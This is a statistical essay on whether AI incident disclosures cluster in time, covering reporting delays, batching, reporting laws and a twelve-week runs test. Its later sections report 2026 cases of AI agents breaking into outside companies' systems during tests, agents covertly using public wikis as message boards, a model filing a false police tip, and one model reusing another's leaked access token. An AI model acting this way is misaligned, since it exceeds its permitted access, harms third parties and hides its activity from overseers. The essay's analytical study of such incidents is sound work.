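The proof uses two facts about counts that follow the Poisson formula. One is that the sum of independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count. The other is less obvious. Suppose the number of incidents in a day is a Poisson count with mean *m*, and each incident independently becomes public quickly with probability *p* or slowly with probability $q = 1-p$. The probability of *h* quick incidents and *t* slow ones is

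$$e^{-m}\frac{m^{h+t}}{(h+t)!}\binom{h+t}{h}p^hq^t=\left(e^{-mp}\frac{(mp)^h}{h!}\right)\left(e^{-mq}\frac{(mq)^t}{t!}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the product of two Poisson probabilities, so the two counts are independent. If three incidents from last Monday are already public, this says nothing about how many more from that Monday are still to come. The same holds with any number of possible delays, and the rest of the argument is bookkeeping:

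1. The numbers of incidents on different days are independent Poisson counts with mean *m*.
2. Sort each day's incidents by delay. If a share $p_0$ become public the same day, a share $p_1$ the next day and so on, the groups are independent Poisson counts with means $mp_0$, $mp_1$ and so on.
3. Friday's disclosures consist of Friday's incidents with no delay, Thursday's with a delay of one day, Wednesday's with a delay of two, and so on. Their total is a Poisson count with mean $m(p_0+p_1+p_2+\dots)=m$.
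4. Saturday's disclosures come from different groups, because no incident becomes public for the first time twice. The counts for the two days are therefore independent.

Step 3 assumes that incidents were occurring long before the record began. If the record starts with the developer's first product, the early months have few disclosures because incidents with long reporting delays haven't been disclosed yet. Monthly disclosures then rise even though the incident rate is constant.

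If the incident rate changes, the disclosures still form a Poisson process, but their rate at any time is a weighted average of earlier incident rates. Growth in incidents therefore appears later and more smoothly in the disclosures.

### Why delays hide real clusters

The same averaging weakens clusters. One of the calendars used earlier had an incident in each of months 10 to 15 of a 24-month record, which gave three runs and a p-value of 0.0002. Suppose these six incidents become public after the following delays:

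| Month of the incident | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in months | 0 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Month of disclosure | 10 | 16 | 13 | 21 | 17 | 15 |

The disclosure calendar has nine runs and a p-value of 0.39, so the test misses a cluster that was obvious in the occurrence dates.

Delays can erase clusters. Suppose a developer alternates between three bad months, with an average of four incidents each, and three months with none, and that every delay from zero to five months is equally likely. Each month's disclosures then include, on average, a sixth of the incidents from that month and from each of the five before it. Three of those six months are always bad, so every month averages two disclosures, as it would if the incident rate were constant. Over 24 months, the occurrence calendar has eight runs and a p-value of 0.030 if every bad month has at least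 one incident. On the disclosure calendar, the test is no more likely to reject randomness than it would be with random data, however long the record.

If every incident were reported exactly five months late, every date would shift equally and the clusters would stay intact. Delays distort the test when they vary, and the distortion depends on how large the variation is relative to the length of the clusters. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found that deepfake incidents since 2021 came to light after a median of one day and a mean of 17 days. With delays that short, counting incidents by month of disclosure is nearly as good as counting them by month of occurrence. But in the data of Allmendinger and colleagues, where the middle half of the delays ranged from 5 to 485 days, a two-month cluster would be spread over more than a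 year.

### Batching

The argument for independent delays fails if a developer collects incidents and publishes them together, as OpenAI did with six in September 2026, because they then all have the same disclosure date.

Suppose six incidents occurred in months 2, 6, 9, 13, 17 and 21 of a 24-month record and the developer published them all in month 22. The runs test scores each month 0 or 1, so the batch becomes a single 1. The disclosure calendar then has three runs, the most possible with one incident month, and the p-value is 1. A test based on monthly counts gives a very different result, because the variance-to-mean ratio is 6 for the disclosure dates, compared with 0.78 for the occurrence dates. The probability that six independent incidents all fall in the same month is about one in eight million, so an analyst who mistook the disclosure dates for occurrence dates would see overwhelming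 evidence of clustering.

The runs test avoids the false alarm only when the whole batch falls within one period, and it does so by discarding nearly all the information. If the developer instead publishes the same backlog at a rate of one incident a week, a one-year weekly calendar has a block of six ones, which gives a p-value of about 0.000003 when the block is away from the ends of the record. A monthly calendar would usually have just two neighbouring ones and a p-value of 0.18. The longer period is therefore safer when a developer is known to release incidents over several weeks.

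Regular batches have the opposite effect, making the calendar seem to alternate regardless of when the incidents happened. A developer that publishes at the end of every quarter produces the sequence 0 0 1, repeated eight times in two years. This sequence has 16 runs, while random orderings average 11.7 and only 2.6% of them have at least that many.

### The unfinished end of the record

Occurrence dates avoid both blurring and batching, but some incidents from the last few months are not public yet, so days near the end of the calendar are marked zero and will later change to one.

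Suppose a developer has had an incident every month for two years, but the incidents from the last four months are still unknown. The calendar then has 20 ones followed by four zeros, which gives two runs and a p-value of 0.0002. Once the missing incidents are reported, the sequence is all ones and the p-value is 1. The effect is milder when incidents are less frequent. If each month has a 50% chance of an incident and the last four months are false zeros, the calendar has 11 runs on average, compared with about 12.3 expected if the order were random.

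Disclosure calendars don't have false zeros of this kind, since the last month is complete as soon as it ends. But they blur the timing of incidents throughout the record, while occurrence calendars are incomplete at the end. The easiest solution is to use occurrence dates but end the record early enough that nearly all the incidents in it have become public. With a median delay of one day, this removes a few months, but with delays of more than a year it could remove most of a short record.

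Epidemiologists have the same problem with recent cases of a disease, and they correct for it with a method called *nowcasting*. The analyst uses past incidents to estimate the share that usually becomes public within a given time, then divides the known count by that share. If 40% of incidents become public within a month and two are known from last month, the estimate is 2/0.4, or five. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues adjusted only the last four months, because 97.7% of incidents since 2021 became public within that time. They also limited the multiplier to five, since a single early report could otherwise produce an implausibly large estimate. If many incidents take longer than usual to become public, this limit leaves the estimate too low.

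The correction has a more basic flaw for a runs test, which is that it leaves false zeros unchanged, because zero divided by 0.4 is still zero. If a developer averages one incident a month and 40% are public so far, the splitting property of Poisson counts implies that the number still hidden is a Poisson count with mean 0.6, independent of the number already known. The chance of at least one hidden incident is $1-e^{-0.6}$, or 45%, whether the known number is zero or three, so the analyst can't tell which of the recent zeros are false.

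Adjusting the test's null distribution for reporting delays works better than altering the sequence. If a share $F_t$ of the incidents from month *t* should be public by now, the probability that the month has at least one known incident is $1-e^{-mF_t}$. With *m* equal to 1, that is 63% for an old month and 33% for a month in which only 40% of incidents are public. The analyst can simulate thousands of sequences with these probabilities and compare their numbers of runs with the observed number, as in the simulations for growing incident rates.

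Both corrections need a good estimate of the delays, which is hard to get. An incident from three months ago can only be in the data if its delay was under three months, so recent incidents make delays look shorter than they are. Older incidents don't have this bias, but they may have been disclosed more slowly or more quickly than incidents are now. In the deepfake data, incidents from before 2019 often took several years to be reported. Abraham and colleagues list models that let the delays change over time as future research.

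### Self-driving cars, with and without mandatory reports

Self-driving cars provide the best check on how well a public incident record reflects the timing of real events. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared California's records with 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which had 565 reports in total. The incidents ran from July 2014 to February 2025, and 73 of those 128 months had none.

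If the database picked up a steady share of what happened on the road, months with many collisions should also have many database incidents. There was almost no such relationship. The correlation between the two monthly series from January 2019 was 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Moving the series against each other by up to six months in either direction raised it to 0.20 at best, when the database lagged by two months. Neither figure is statistically significant. (The study gives the length of this shared period as 85 months, although January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74.)

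The researchers interpret the two-month lag as a sign of slow media coverage, but conclude that delay can't be the main reason for the mismatch. The lag may well be noise, since its correlation is the highest of 13. The researchers also say their database series uses incident dates, which slow coverage shouldn't shift.

In a second comparison, the study sorted each month in both records into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", based on the number of incidents and its recent trend. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. The database had no incidents in 46 months, more than half of the total, and the study put all of them in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. It put none of California's months in that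 phase, so those 46 months could not have matched.

The two records also disagreed about when the level of incidents changed. An algorithm that looks for sudden shifts found five in the California record and three in the database, and two of these coincided. The clearest example is the robotaxi company Cruise, whose collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly none after it suspended operations in October 2023. In the database, self-driving incidents rose slightly over the next six months, though not significantly. The researchers attribute the rise to the press coverage.

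Some of the mismatch is unrelated to reporting. The database includes incidents outside California and incidents that aren't collisions, such as a navigation app that directed drivers towards wildfires. It also has very few incidents per month, which limits the correlation. Suppose California had an average of ten collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and the database recorded a random 6% of them. The correlation would be only about 0.37. The observed correlation is lower, at 0.12, which suggests that the database doesn't record collisions at random, probably because most are too minor for the press to cover.

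### What the delays in the study mean

The mean reporting delay for the self-driving incidents was 170 days. Abraham and colleagues define the delay as the report date minus the incident date, but don't say whether they used only the first report of each incident. There were more than seven reports per incident. If later reports were included, an article about a trial two years after a crash would count as a two-year delay, even if the crash was on the news the same evening. The time to first disclosure may therefore be much shorter than 170 days.

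The study also fitted a curve to the delays, a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. The fitted values (2.84 for the mean of the logarithm and 2.59 for its standard deviation) imply a median of $e^{2.84}$, or 17 days, and a mean of

$$e^{\,2.84+2.59^2/2}\approx 490 \text{ days}$$

This is almost three times the stated mean. The difference comes from a few extremely long delays that the curve allows for but the data can't contain, because the researchers dropped any delay over five years. Cutting the curve off at five years as well lowers its mean to about 110 days, so the mean is a poor guide to such delays.

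The choice of curve also affects how much of a record is usable. The researchers treated the last six months as incomplete because 95% of the delays in their data were shorter than that. Under the fitted curve, only about 82% of incidents would be public after six months, and reaching 95% would take more than three years.

### A runs test on self-driving incidents

The 75 incidents fell in 55 of the 128 months, leaving 73 months without one. Over all orderings of the months with and without incidents, the average number of runs is 63.7 and the standard deviation is 5.5, so a one-sided test at the 0.05 threshold rejects randomness at 54 runs or fewer. The study shows the monthly series only in charts, so the number of runs is unknown.

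The published totals do allow a check on clustering within months. If the 75 self-driving incidents had fallen independently over 128 months at a constant rate, about 71 months would have been empty, and 73 were. The variance of the monthly counts was only 1.2 times their mean. The incidents therefore show little sign of clustering in particular months, although neither figure depends on the order of the months.

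Any future runs test will need an adjustment for growth. Abraham and colleagues found that the expected number of incidents rose by about 44% every 37 months. By the formula for a drifting rate, this growth removes about three runs on average. The test would then reject randomness roughly 13% of the time instead of 5%, even if months were independent.

California's own record has too many collisions to score each month simply by whether one occurred, so it needs shorter periods or median scoring. The study states that there was at least one collision in every month from January 2019, although it also gives the monthly range as 0 to 22. Cruise's collisions alone would give a sequence of mostly ones until October 2023 and mostly zeros afterwards. That sequence would have few runs, but the reason would be that Cruise's cars were no longer on the road.

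### Legal deadlines

California's collision reports are useful for studying the timing of incidents because they are mandatory, prompt and public. The new laws on advanced AI also require prompt reports but keep them confidential.

| Law | Deadline for reporting to the authorities | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Anonymised, aggregated information, yearly from January 2027 |
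| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer establishes, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | Anonymised, aggregated information, yearly from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text on the legal database CounselStack, it also requires developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) contains the same 24-hour rule and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

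In the EU, the limits of 2 to 15 days cited by Shaffer Shane and colleagues apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. An amendment postponed the main rules for these systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The reporting duty is in a different part of the Act, but it probably has little practical effect until the postponed rules apply. The Act sets no number of days for the most powerful general-purpose models, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). For these models, the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets limits of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths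 and fifteen for other serious harm.

All these deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, not when it happens. If an agent breaks into an outside system in March and its developer notices in August, a report in late August is on time. The laws can shorten the time between discovery and report, but they can't make developers discover incidents sooner.

Even so, the state offices will have better data for a runs test than anyone else, because the reporting forms in both California and New York include a field for the date of the incident. Researchers will find these data hard to get, because both states exempt the reports from their public records laws. CalMatters (2025) notes that California's yearly report won't identify the models involved, and researchers can't turn a yearly total for all developers into a monthly sequence for one. In the EU, reports go to several different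 authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues found no duty to combine them or make them public.

The laws also cover far fewer events than the incident databases. In New York, for example, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's definition is similar, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report the Hugging Face break-in. Developers may still report more than they have to. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes one such case in the EU. A register that mixes mandatory and voluntary reports would partly reflect how cautious each company's lawyers are.

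### When a law starts in the middle of a record

If a reporting law makes more incidents public, its start date can look like the start of a cluster. Suppose a developer averages one incident a month for two years, and a law raises the share entering the public record from 20% in the first year to 90% in the second. The probability that a month has a recorded incident rises from 18% to 59%. The 24 months then contain 10.1 runs on average, compared with about 12 expected under the test's null hypothesis, even though the developer's behaviour did not change.

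The analyst can correct for this as for growth, by starting the record when the law takes effect or by shuffling the months before and after that date separately. The analyst may also need to leave out the first few weeks under a new law, because developers may use them to report a backlog.

The start date of a reporting law affects comparisons between developers even more, since the law usually applies to all the large ones at once. Their records all become denser in the same month, so the synchrony test gives p-values that are too low, as it does when several developers' incident counts grow together. A record of incidents from 2025 to 2028 would include the start dates in California and New York and both of the postponed dates in the EU, so a test that allows for all four would have to use stretches of five months to a year.

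## Disclosures that prompt other disclosures

A reporting law or a single prominent case can make many incidents public within a few weeks. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases, journalists questioned other developers, and volunteers looked for traces on the web. A *prompted disclosure* is one that somebody makes because a developer, journalist or regulator has raised a similar case.

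Random delays create no false clusters if they are independent of one another. Delays before prompted disclosures are not independent, because a single event ends many of them at about the same time.

### Key events and the threshold for publication

Kepplinger and Habermeier studied the same effect in newspapers. In *The Impact of Key Events on the Presentation of Reality* (1995), they compared German press coverage before and after several spectacular "key events". Afterwards, the press published more reports of similar events, although such events had not become more frequent. A reader who judged by the number of reports would have concluded that the problem was getting worse.

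Vasterman's *Media-Hype* (2005) describes how a news wave of this kind sustains itself. Its main example is Dutch coverage of "senseless violence" after a fatal street assault in Leeuwarden in 1997. Once the phrase caught on, journalists reported assaults they would previously have ignored and presented them as further cases of the same problem. Politicians and campaigners reacted, and journalists then reported those reactions.

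A newspaper reports an event if a journalist judges it worth printing, but an AI incident must pass several filters before it enters a database. A key event can loosen several of these filters at once. If it doubles the share of incidents that pass each of three filters, eight times as many enter the database.

A backlog of unpublished incidents makes the effect larger. Suppose that 20 past incidents are unknown to the public and that each has a 1% chance of being disclosed in any given week. The chance of at least one disclosure in a week is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If a prominent case raises each incident's weekly chance to 10%, the chance of at least one disclosure in the following week rises to 88%. Without new incidents the backlog shrinks, so after twelve weeks fewer than six are left on average and the chance is down to 44%. Disclosures therefore go through a quiet period, a busy one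 and a gradual decline, even if the incidents were spread evenly over the previous year.

### The disclosures of 2026

The first public notice of the Hugging Face break-in was the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. It attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent but said the company didn't know which model had powered the agent. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

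Anthropic began a review two days later, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that OpenAI's disclosure was the reason. The company went through 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and by July 24 it had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations. It notified its testing partner and the organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic also encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

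More disclosures followed within a week. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its tests in late July, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. The same day, OpenAI (2026) described its part in those tests and a separate break-in at a real website. The outside firm that ran the test had told OpenAI about the break-in on July 29, two days after Anthropic alerted the firm to Anthropic's own cases.

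Meta confirmed a similar case after the news site The Information reported it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, dates the report to Thursday, August 6, but Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) puts Meta's statement on Wednesday, as does a letter to the company from Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Both days are in the same week, so the discrepancy doesn't affect a weekly sequence. Meta's spokesperson compared the model's behaviour to "previously reported instances with other companies". By then the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) had created a tag to track accidental cyberattacks. Having such a category makes the next case easier to recognise and report.

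In the next case, outside researcher Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues reported on September 4 that OpenAI agents had been using a little-visited German wiki as a message board. They had started looking for agents on the internet "in the wake of the Hugging Face attack" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). According to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

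Other people then looked for more sites. On September 9, Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Everyone they spoke to put the number of further sites above ten, and two gave counts of 18 and 23. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a volunteer group, Swarmchasers, with its own list of at least 14 sites. Many of these had only a handful of posts and had not been independently confirmed.

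Also on September 9, the date given by Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic had found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an AI evaluation organisation that was preparing an independent investigation of the first three. So OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic then found and disclosed another break-in because it was preparing for an investigation of the review's results.

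On September 18, after an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal*, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, again during a test by an outside firm (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google had been one of the only AI labs without a disclosed security lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). After two months of such news, reporters had reason to check on a developer that had disclosed nothing.

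A timeline of AI safety developments by the Associated Press (AP) contains the remaining cases:

- September 24: Australia's prime minister made public that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal on June 18, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it.
- September 25: OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways, and Transluce reported an unsuccessful attempt to hack a site of the Education Department.
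- September 28: Transluce reported the attempts on Library and Archives Canada, which it did not confidently attribute to OpenAI.
- October 9: Anthropic disclosed that on July 18 a Claude model had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam.

Some of the later cases are much less serious than the first. In the US government case, OpenAI found no sign of a compromise, and nobody forwarded the Philadelphia tip to the police. A year earlier, a developer might not have published either case. A lower threshold for disclosure would produce this pattern, although serious cases, such as the Australian breach, were still being disclosed in late September.

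The evidence that one disclosure prompted another varies in strength. Anthropic and the wiki researchers both named the Hugging Face case as their reason for searching. For Meta and Google, the record shows only that journalists found the incidents first, and we can only infer that earlier cases led them to look. The UK institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, so the institute would probably have found the problem without any scandal, though the scandal may have affected how quickly it published.

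A key event can also delay disclosures. Satter and Seetharaman report that OpenAI kept the wiki incident secret while it dealt with the fallout from the July break-in at Hugging Face. Nolan reports that two members of Congress asked the company after the break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and that one of them says it refused to answer. OpenAI said publicly that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the break-in. A very serious first case can thus make a company's later cases look too minor to publish, while making journalists more interested in them.

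### A runs test on twelve weeks

The calculations below, which are not the AP's, cover the twelve weeks from July 20, the Monday before OpenAI's disclosure, to October 11, just after the last entry in the AP timeline. A week scores 1 if at least one incident became public during it. The fuller list adds the disclosures described above and the six incidents that OpenAI published on September 16.

| Week from | In the AP timeline | Not in the AP timeline | AP list | Fuller list |
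|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 20 | OpenAI (Hugging Face) | | 1 | 1 |
| July 27 | Anthropic, three cases | | 1 | 1 |
| August 3 | Meta | UK institute, OpenAI | 1 | 1 |
| August 10 | | | 0 | 0 |
| August 17 | | | 0 | 0 |
| August 24 | | | 0 | 0 |
| August 31 | | German wiki | 0 | 1 |
| September 7 | | Anthropic, fourth case | 0 | 1 |
| September 14 | Google | OpenAI, six cases | 1 | 1 |
| September 21 | Australia, US government sites | | 1 | 1 |
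| September 28 | Canada | | 1 | 1 |
| October 5 | Anthropic, false tip | | 1 | 1 |

The AP list has seven ones, five zeros and three runs, while the average over all orderings is 6.8 runs. Of the 792 orderings, two have two runs and ten have three, so the exact one-sided p-value is 12/792, or 0.015. This is evidence of clustering by the usual standard.

The result doesn't survive small changes to the list:

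| Disclosures counted | Sequence | Runs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP list | 111000001111 | 3 | 0.015 |
| AP list without the unattributed Canadian case | 111000001101 | 5 | 0.18 |
| AP list with the German wiki | 111000101111 | 5 | 0.28 |
| Fuller list | 111000111111 | 3 | 0.055 |
| Fuller list, Hugging Face case dated July 16 | 011000111111 | 4 | 0.11 |

Adding the wiki case of September 4 splits the quiet spell in two, which raises the p-value from 0.015 to 0.28. Adding Anthropic's fourth case five days later closes the gap again and brings it down to 0.055. The fuller list has three runs, as many as the AP list, but its p-value is more than three times as high. This is because the number of orderings with three runs or fewer is always

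$$2+(n_1-1)+(n_0-1)=N,$$

or 12 in a record of twelve weeks, however the weeks divide into ones and zeros. With five zeros, these 12 are out of 792 possible orderings. With three zeros, there are only 220 orderings, so three runs are less surprising.

The last row of the table applies the definition of a disclosure date strictly and uses July 16, when Hugging Face first made the break-in public, which was in the week before the record begins. An analyst who wants to know when OpenAI's incidents became public could reasonably prefer July 21, because nobody outside could have linked the case to OpenAI before then. The p-value is twice as high with the earlier date.

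The coding of the three empty weeks in August is also open to question. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) came out on August 26, in the last of them. It doesn't count as a new disclosure because it gave a fuller account of a known incident, but an analyst might count some of the other intrusions it describes separately. That month's newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, mentioned an AI agent that had hacked a gym's booking system after its user asked for a place in a class. That case belongs on the list only if the list extends beyond tests and training by large developers. If the first or last of the three weeks were changed to a 1, the p-value would be 0.18. Changing the middle week instead would separate the two remaining zeros and raise the p-value to 1.

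These sequences also combine several developers, while the original question was whether incidents cluster at each one. OpenAI had new cases in the weeks of July 20, August 3, August 31, September 14 and September 21:

1 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 0

That makes eight runs and a p-value of 0.85. But on July 28, OpenAI added to its first announcement that models in other tests had also accessed a few outside accounts, and on September 9 Reuters reported the additional websites. If both disclosures count as new incidents, the sequence becomes 111000111100, with four runs and a p-value of 0.08. Meta and Google each have only one week with a disclosure, so their sequences provide almost no information about clustering.

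### Why the low p-value means little

Even if the AP list were complete, the p-value of 0.015 would overstate the evidence. The record starts with the disclosure that drew interest to the subject and ends with the latest entry on the list, so the first and last weeks must be ones. Only the ten weeks between them can vary. The five ones and five zeros in those weeks can be ordered in 252 ways, six of which put the zeros in a single block, so the corrected p-value is 0.024. For the fuller list, the same correction gives 8/120, or 0.067.

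The choice of window matters more than this correction suggests. If the record had started twelve weeks earlier, with no similar case made public in those weeks and the Hugging Face disclosure still dated July 21, the fuller list would have four runs in 24 weeks and a p-value of 0.0002. Both windows contain the same disclosures, but the clustering looks doubtful in the shorter one and overwhelming in the longer one. Nobody chose either window before the events, and nobody would have run the test if the summer had been quiet.

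Journalists also selected the cases. The AP describes its list as "some notable events" since the attack on Hugging Face, which is sensible for a news story but isn't a sampling rule. A news timeline needs only a few clear turning points, and a journalist can leave out a case that resembles an earlier one. In a runs test, that omission can put a zero where there should be a one. Two such omissions, the German wiki and Anthropic's fourth case, lengthened the quiet spell in the AP list from three weeks to five.

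The null hypothesis, that every ordering of the weeks is equally likely, is also known to be false before the test is applied. Anthropic's review could not have come before the disclosure that prompted it, and the investigation of Anthropic's cases could not have come before Anthropic published them. A low p-value would therefore only confirm what Anthropic had already written on its website. It would not show whether models misbehaved more in some weeks than in others.

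Removing the prompted disclosures doesn't leave enough data for a test. Only the Hugging Face case and the UK institute's case clearly began with a security alarm rather than a search or an inquiry. If the Hugging Face case is dated July 21, the two became public in the first and third weeks. Coding those two weeks as ones and the other ten as zeros gives four runs and a p-value of 0.45.

### The same incidents by date of occurrence

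The order in which the incidents happened is very different from the order in which they became public.

| Incident | Occurrence | Disclosure | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth case | January, day unknown | September 9 | 221 to 251 |
| Anthropic, first three cases | Earliest in April, others undated | July 30 | At most 120 |
| Google | May, day unknown | September 18 | 110 to 140 |
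| German wiki | From May 24 | September 4 | 103 |
| Canada | May 28 and June 9 | September 28 | 123 and 111 |
| Australia | June 18 | September 24 | 98 |
| Hugging Face | July 10 to 12 | July 16 | 6 from the start |
| Anthropic, false tip | July 18 | October 9 | 83 |
| UK institute's tests | July 25 to 28 | August 4 | 7 to 10 |
| Meta | Undated | August 5 | Unknown |

The Hugging Face break-in was the first of these cases to become public but one of the last to happen. It can't have caused the incidents of January to June, although it helped reveal several of them.

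Every case in the AP timeline with a known occurrence date was over by July 18, so none of them happened in the twelve weeks of the test. If the undated cases were also over by then, the occurrence sequence for those weeks would be all zeros. The only dated exception in the table above is the UK institute's case, which the AP left out.

Testing the occurrence dates therefore requires an earlier window. The twelve weeks before July 20 start on April 27. The AP timeline and OpenAI's own account date five incident weeks within them: the weeks of May 25 and June 8 for Canada, June 15 for Australia, July 6 for Hugging Face and July 13 for the false tip:

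0 0 0 0 / 1 / 0 / 1 1 / 0 0 / 1 1

There are six runs, compared with an average of 6.8 (p = 0.42). So the disclosures look clustered on the AP list, but the dated incidents behind them do not.

Several dates are uncertain, however. If Google's three break-ins in May all fell in one week, the p-value would be between 0.39 and 0.82, depending on the week. The wiki case could have started on either of two dates, since Willison's account of the research says that agents made test edits on another wiki on May 11 and began posting on the German one on May 24. Adding this case to the five dated weeks gives a p-value of 0.82 with the earlier date and 0.39 with the later one.

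The cases without any date matter even more. They include Meta's, at least one of Anthropic's first three, and the events on US government websites. If Google's break-ins came in the last week of May and three undated cases filled every later gap, the sequence would be four zeros followed by eight ones, which is two runs and gives a p-value of 0.004. If the uncertain cases instead fell in the weeks of April 27, May 11 and June 22, every remaining zero would be isolated and the p-value would be 1.

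The value of 0.42 is therefore not evidence that the incidents happened in random order. Even with perfect dates, twelve periods are too few to detect moderate clustering reliably.

Prompted searches can also distort occurrence dates. Many investigators who followed up the German wiki searched other sites for identical text from around the same time, or for similar usernames. This is a good way to find more activity by the same agents, but it mostly finds activity from the same weeks. An unrelated group of agents that had used a different website in February, under different names, would be much harder to find this way. The resulting list would be concentrated in May, June and July even if such activity had been just as common in other months.

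### What prompted reviews add to the record

A wave of disclosures is still useful for learning how many incidents happened and what they involved, and the record improved a great deal in the months after July 2026. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had detected the intrusion, so without the review those incidents might never have been recorded. The wiki's moderators had noticed the strange edits and deleted pages in June, but the public learned of the case only through a group of researchers who were looking for AI agents.

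Reviews can also produce better data on timing than the press does, provided they cover a whole archive in the same way. An article about an incident appears when an editor thinks readers will care, whereas a search through every stored test run is about as likely to find an incident from February as one from July. A study of timing needs that consistency. The company can also date each incident from its logs, so the test no longer depends on when the public found out.

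Anthropic's two reviews show how much the apparent timing of incidents depends on which transcripts are searched. The first found six test runs that had broken into outside systems, about one in 23,500 of those examined, and the earliest dated from April. But it had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained the January case. The public record on July 30 therefore suggested that such incidents at Anthropic had started in the spring, and on September 9 it included one from the winter. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million, which a Claude model reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

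A runs test on these incidents would also require Anthropic to publish the date of each one and the number of tests it ran each week. Even then, the runs test would have little power with only four incidents. It could have more power for less serious behaviour, which is more common, if the company dated and counted those cases in the same way.

Comparing developers is harder because they don't search equally thoroughly. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that almost no other developer could run an investigation on this scale. A developer that searches its archive thoroughly will have more ones in its sequence than a developer that waits for a journalist's inquiry, even if their models behaved identically. And if several developers react to the same scandal by reviewing only the few months before it, the incidents they find will fall in the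 same months. A synchrony test could then give a low p-value because of the shared search period, even if the occurrence dates are accurate.

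## What clustering would and would not indicate

If a runs test gives a low p-value, the periods with incidents were probably not in random order, but the result doesn't explain why. There are five broad explanations, and several can be true at once:

- Chance: random sequences produce a p-value below 0.05 up to one time in 20.
- A changing rate at one developer: growth, a product launch or a faulty model makes incidents more likely in some months than in others.
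- A shared cause: several developers rely on the same testing firm or software component, or release similar models at about the same time.
- Contagion: one incident makes later ones more likely, for example because attackers copy a method that worked on another developer's model.
- Reporting effects: incidents become public together, whenever they happened.

Insurers make similar distinctions. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) separates cyber risks into three kinds. Idiosyncratic risks are independent from firm to firm, systematic risks come from a weakness that many firms share, and systemic risks spread between firms, as a computer worm does. An insurer can average out independent losses over a large pool of clients, but not losses that arrive together.

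A single event can fit two of these explanations. During the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026, an OpenAI model reused an access token for the software site GitHub that another lab's agent had left in public view, according to OpenAI. This was a small case of contagion, because one model's misbehaviour helped another's. But both models were taking the same kind of test, with internet access on and some safeguards off, so the two incidents also had a shared cause. From the dates alone, a reader would learn only that both models misbehaved in the last week of July.

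### Two routes to the same counts

Accident researchers faced this problem in 1920, when the epidemiologist Major Greenwood and the statistician Udny Yule studied accidents among women in British munitions factories. Some workers had more accidents than the Poisson formula predicted. These workers may have been more accident-prone from the start, or one accident may have made a worker more likely to have another. Greenwood and Yule derived a formula, now called the negative binomial distribution, for the first case. In 1943 William Feller pointed out that the second case, known as contagion, can lead to the same formula.

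The argument works equally well for AI developers. Suppose first that nothing is contagious and each developer has incidents at a constant yearly rate $\lambda$, but that the rate differs between developers. Greenwood and Yule assumed that the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers with the density

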